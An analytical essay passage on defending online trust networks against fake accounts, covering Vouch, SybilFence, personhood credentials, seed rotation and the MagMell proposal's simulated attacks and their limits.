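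### Vouching for programmers

Open-source software projects have the same problem with code submissions. For decades, the effort of understanding and changing a program kept out most unqualified contributors, but AI tools removed that filter, as Mitchell Hashimoto explains in *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026). In February 2026 he released Vouch, a tool that keeps a text file of people whom a project's maintainers have vouched for or denounced. It can automatically close code submissions from anyone who hasn't been vouched for. Hashimoto's own project, Ghostty, uses it.

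Vouch specifies no penalty for a maintainer who vouches carelessly. Hashimoto leaves such policies to each project, saying "I'm not the value police for the world" in the launch statement reproduced in *Vouch* (Willison, 2026).

A project can also import other projects' lists, which creates a trust graph whose nodes are whole projects. Trust doesn't shrink as it passes along these links, whereas Tournesol passes on only a fraction of the voucher's trust. If a hundred projects import one another's lists and accept every name on them, an operator needs only one vouch, from the least careful project, to get into all hundred. Denunciations can spread in the same way, so a maintainer with a grudge could shut a programmer out of projects that have never dealt with that programmer.

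A programmer posting as rosslazer in *Show HN* has built an index that combines the lists across GitHub and gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars. The next planned step is to let Vouch use these scores to approve contributors automatically. GitHub users can star a project for free, so an operator could create a project, star it with Sybils, and use it to vouch for more Sybils. The index would be much safer if it started from a few chosen projects and passed trust through the lists that projects import.

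An AI agent can also earn a vouch honestly by fixing a few real bugs. A project that only wants good code may not mind, but the vouch gives no protection against an operator who plans to slip in something harmful later. Honest beginners face the extra step of getting a maintainer's attention before submitting any work. That is easier than having to know someone on the project already, but the tool exists because maintainers are short of time.

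### Counting refusals

SybilFence, Cao and Yang's system, makes attack edges less valuable instead of more expensive. An operator who sends friend requests to strangers can't tell in advance who is careless, so the accepted requests come with refusals from more careful people. SybilFence gives each account a weight:

Weight = 1 − α × refusals received / number of friends

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. The constant α sets how heavily a refusal counts, and an ignored request counts as a refusal. Each link's weight is the lower of the weights of the two accounts it joins. SybilRank then runs as usual, except that accounts divide their trust among their friends in proportion to the links' weights.

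With α = 1, and assuming that an account gained all its friends through its own requests, the acceptance rates from Renren and the socialbot experiment give these weights:

| Account | Requests accepted | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Sybil on Renren | 26% | 0 |
| Socialbot approaching friends of friends | 55% | 0.18 |
| Ordinary user on Renren | 79% | 0.73 |
| Socialbot approaching people with many mutual friends | 80% | 0.75 |

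The method eliminates the crude Sybils of 2011, but a patient Sybil that makes friends through friends does as well as an ordinary person.

Cao and Yang tested SybilFence by attaching 5,000 simulated Sybils to a sample of 10,000 Facebook users. Two hundred of the Sybils sent friend requests to honest users, and most of the rest were connected to honest users only through those 200. SybilFence's AUC was 10–20% higher than SybilRank's. When Cao and Yang increased the requests sent by each of the 200 from four to 36, attack edges grew from about 500 to about 3,000. SybilRank's accuracy fell sharply, while SybilFence's hardly changed.

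These results depend on honest users' friend requests rarely being refused. The main tests assumed that 1% were refused, compared with 21% on Renren. In another test, honest users refused 40% of requests from the 200 active Sybils, while the researchers gradually raised the refusal rate for honest users' own requests. Once that rate reached 25%, SybilFence did worse than SybilRank. This happened before the two refusal rates were equal because Sybils always accept one another's requests, which gives them friends without refusals. On a network like Renren, someone running fake accounts who got their refusal rate down to 40% would leave SybilFence with little or no advantage.

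Language models could help with that by picking out people who are likely to accept and writing to each of them first. A human helper can do even more by introducing a Sybil to their own friends. Among honest newcomers, the burden falls on those who know few people. Someone who writes to 20 people and hears back from ten gets a weight of zero, the same as a Renren Sybil.

SybilFence handles false accusations well, because people can refuse only accounts that have sent them a request. A group of Sybils therefore can't lower the weight of someone who never sends them one, though they could encourage people to send requests and then refuse them. The method needs links that require consent. Nobody refuses a follow on X, so a feed built on follows would have to use other complaints, such as spam reports, or apply penalties only after bad votes, as SumUp does.

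### One account per person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that shows its holder is a distinct real person without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder uses it to create a separate pseudonym for each service. A service can then recognize a second account made with the same credential, but two services cannot tell that their pseudonyms belong to the same person.

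Such a credential limits the votes an operator can gain when fake accounts befriend honest users. Under SumUp, a Sybil with as many honest friends as the Sybils on Renren had could let over a hundred more Sybils vote. If every account needs a credential, an operator with ten credentials has only ten votes, however many friends the accounts make. Credentials also stop a banned user from returning under a new name, as long as the service remembers the old pseudonym. They could also spare newcomers from having to find someone to vouch for them, since a service could give every credential holder a small amount of trust from the first day.

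The issuer still has to establish that each person is distinct. World, the best-known service of this kind, scans people's irises. Another method is the "pseudonym party", where everyone gathers in person at the same time and each person gets one token. This meets Douceur's condition that all tests happen simultaneously, so nobody can attend two parties.

A credential limits how many accounts a person can open, but not who or what uses them. A student can rent an account to an operator, who then lets a language model run it. If an account rents for $10 a month, the 200 votes that match the flood warning cost $2,000, plus the cost of the links. If the seller runs ten campaigns that month, the rental comes to $200 for each. Repeated face scans would make renting more awkward, but account holders can be paid to sit through them, and everyone else would have to give up more privacy.

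Strict rules also exclude people who have no documents, live far from an issuer or won't hand over biometric data. A service can help them by accepting several issuers. But if the issuers don't check with one another, someone who visits five of them can open five accounts, though that is still far fewer than a thousand.

New designs still use credentials as a supplement. Prost's November 2026 proposal accepts proof of personhood as one of several ways to join, alongside a vouch from a member or an institution, or recognition from at least two research communities. None of its simulations include credentials.

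### Seeds that are harder to capture

Prost also proposes using five separate sets of seeds to reduce the risk from dishonest ones. The network calculates trust from each set, and an account's score is the median of the five results. An operator who controls two of the sets can't push a score outside the range that the other three give. Min-PPR takes the lowest score instead, so a single dishonest seed can ruin an account's score.

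The network would replace a fifth of the seeds in each set every year. It would draw seeds by lot from different fields and types of institution, and reserve a fifth of the seats for members drawn at random regardless of reputation, so that established researchers don't choose only people like themselves. The random seats are fairer, but they also give Sybils a chance to become seeds. Suppose each set has 20 seeds, four of them drawn at random. If Sybils make up 1% of full members, the chance that at least three of the five sets contain a Sybil drawn this way is about 0.06%. If they make up 10%, it is 23%. Rotating seeds therefore depends on another defense to keep Sybils from becoming members.

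The rotation is also slow. Replacing a fifth of each set a year means a seed serves for about five years on average, and Prost's network publishes the list of seeds. An operator could spend years befriending the seeds through AI accounts, or could pay one of them.

Computing scores separately for each reader makes capture less rewarding. Suppose Ana has 100 links, one of them to a Sybil. With ε = 0.15 and Ana as the only seed, the group behind that Sybil gets at least 0.85% of the trust in her ranking. If Ana were the seed for a whole network, the group would get that share in everyone's ranking. With personal rankings, the operator has to win over each reader separately, though language models make that easier to attempt. Personal rankings also hurt unknown authors more than any other remedy does, because each new follower makes them visible to only a small part of the network.

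### Combining the defenses

Prost's network, MagMell, would let researchers publish without prior review and rank their papers afterwards. The proposal starts from eight threats, most of which apply to any trust graph, and derives six constraints:

1. Actions should cost human time, and new identities should cost something too.
2. People who judge others should answer for their judgments.
3. A score should give more weight to recent behavior, and come with a measure of how much evidence supports it.
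4. Reputation should be easier to lose than to gain.
5. Trust should start from chosen nodes, and approval from outside someone's own community should count for more, as in bridging.
6. The measures should be chosen so that raising one of them exposes the attacker on another.

Prost takes the last idea from medicine. HIV quickly became resistant to single drugs, but a virus that resists one drug in a combination is still vulnerable to the others. So MagMell calculates ten measures for each researcher and ranks authors by roughly the lowest of them. When an operator's fake accounts cite a paper, they raise the author's recognition but lower the average standing of the people who cite that author. Ranking by the lowest measure keeps the gain from making up for the loss, as it can when the measures are averaged.

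Prost proves that, in a simplified model where effects add up, either some mix of such attacks raises every measure by more than it costs, or the attacker's net gain can't exceed the gap between their highest and lowest honest measures. The proof doesn't establish which case applies to MagMell.

The simulations compare the two rules. For a newcomer with one strong paper, the change in rank, in percentage points, was:

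| Attack | Ranking by lowest measure | Ranking by average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 AI-generated papers | +3.1 | −10.4 |
| 50 AI-generated papers | −61.4 | −2.3 |
| 20 citations from Sybils | −60.0 | +14.6 |
| 400 citations from Sybils | −61.8 | +42.0 |
| 400 citations from colluding members | −61.8 | −10.7 |

Ranking by the lowest measure penalizes all but the smallest attacks, but it also allows sabotage, because anyone can cite a rival. An operator could ruin a promising newcomer's rank by having 20 Sybils praise the newcomer's paper. MagMell would send the newcomer's account to a human examiner, who could restore its rank, but examiners might then have many such accounts to review.

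The protection has drawbacks for honest researchers. In the standard scenario, the correlation between their rank and true quality was 0.51 under the lowest measure and 0.62 under the average. The network would send about 5% of honest accounts to an examiner. In a more varied population, the rate was 9.5% for people with unusual but legitimate habits, such as reading fast, and 3.5% for everyone else. New accounts start at about the 27th percentile, which is low for a good newcomer but still high enough that 23% of honest members would gain by abandoning their records and starting over.

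When readers reserved a tenth of their reading for the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper got at least five readers within eight weeks rose from 5% to 51%. An excellent newcomer reached the middle of the ranking in 10 weeks instead of 14. A newcomer whose good work the field ignored for a year took about 70 weeks.

Prost is frank about how much of the design is argument, and tested only some of the defenses against the eight threats:

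| Threat | Main defense | What the simulations tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sybils | Vouching, and trust from seeds | Citations from Sybils, but not how Sybils would get in |
| Starting again under a new name | Low starting rank and probation | The temptation, but not whether entry costs deter it |
| Collusion | Limits on mutual citation, and credit for outside approval | Yes |
| False accusations | Critics stake their own reputation | Only honest criticism |
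| Earning trust, then abusing it | Comparing recent and older behavior | No |
| Buying trusted accounts | The same comparison | No |
| Copying the majority's opinion | Rewards for informative judgments | No |
| Automation | Limits on reading and writing | Floods of papers, but not the limits |

Two results show how such defenses fail. In one, a coalition of 5% of the authors in a field, who always cited one another, ranked 45 points above honest authors of the same quality. Flagging the most unusual 2% of accounts only reduced this lead to 34 points, because the colluders were too numerous to be unusual, whereas a fixed limit on mutual citation left them 27 points below the honest authors. In the other, 98% of honest criticisms brought the critic neither reward nor penalty, because too few independent people read bad papers to show whether the critic was right.

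Nobody has built MagMell, and the simulated attackers followed fixed strategies. Some of its rules would do little to stop automated accounts. For example, a member must wait about 15 minutes after opening a 7,000-word paper before judging it, but a program can wait too. Human helpers are a more serious problem. The simulated colluders belonged to one community and cited one another, but an operator could pay established researchers in several fields to cite a paper and never cite them in return. MagMell would reward those citations because they come from trusted people outside the author's community.
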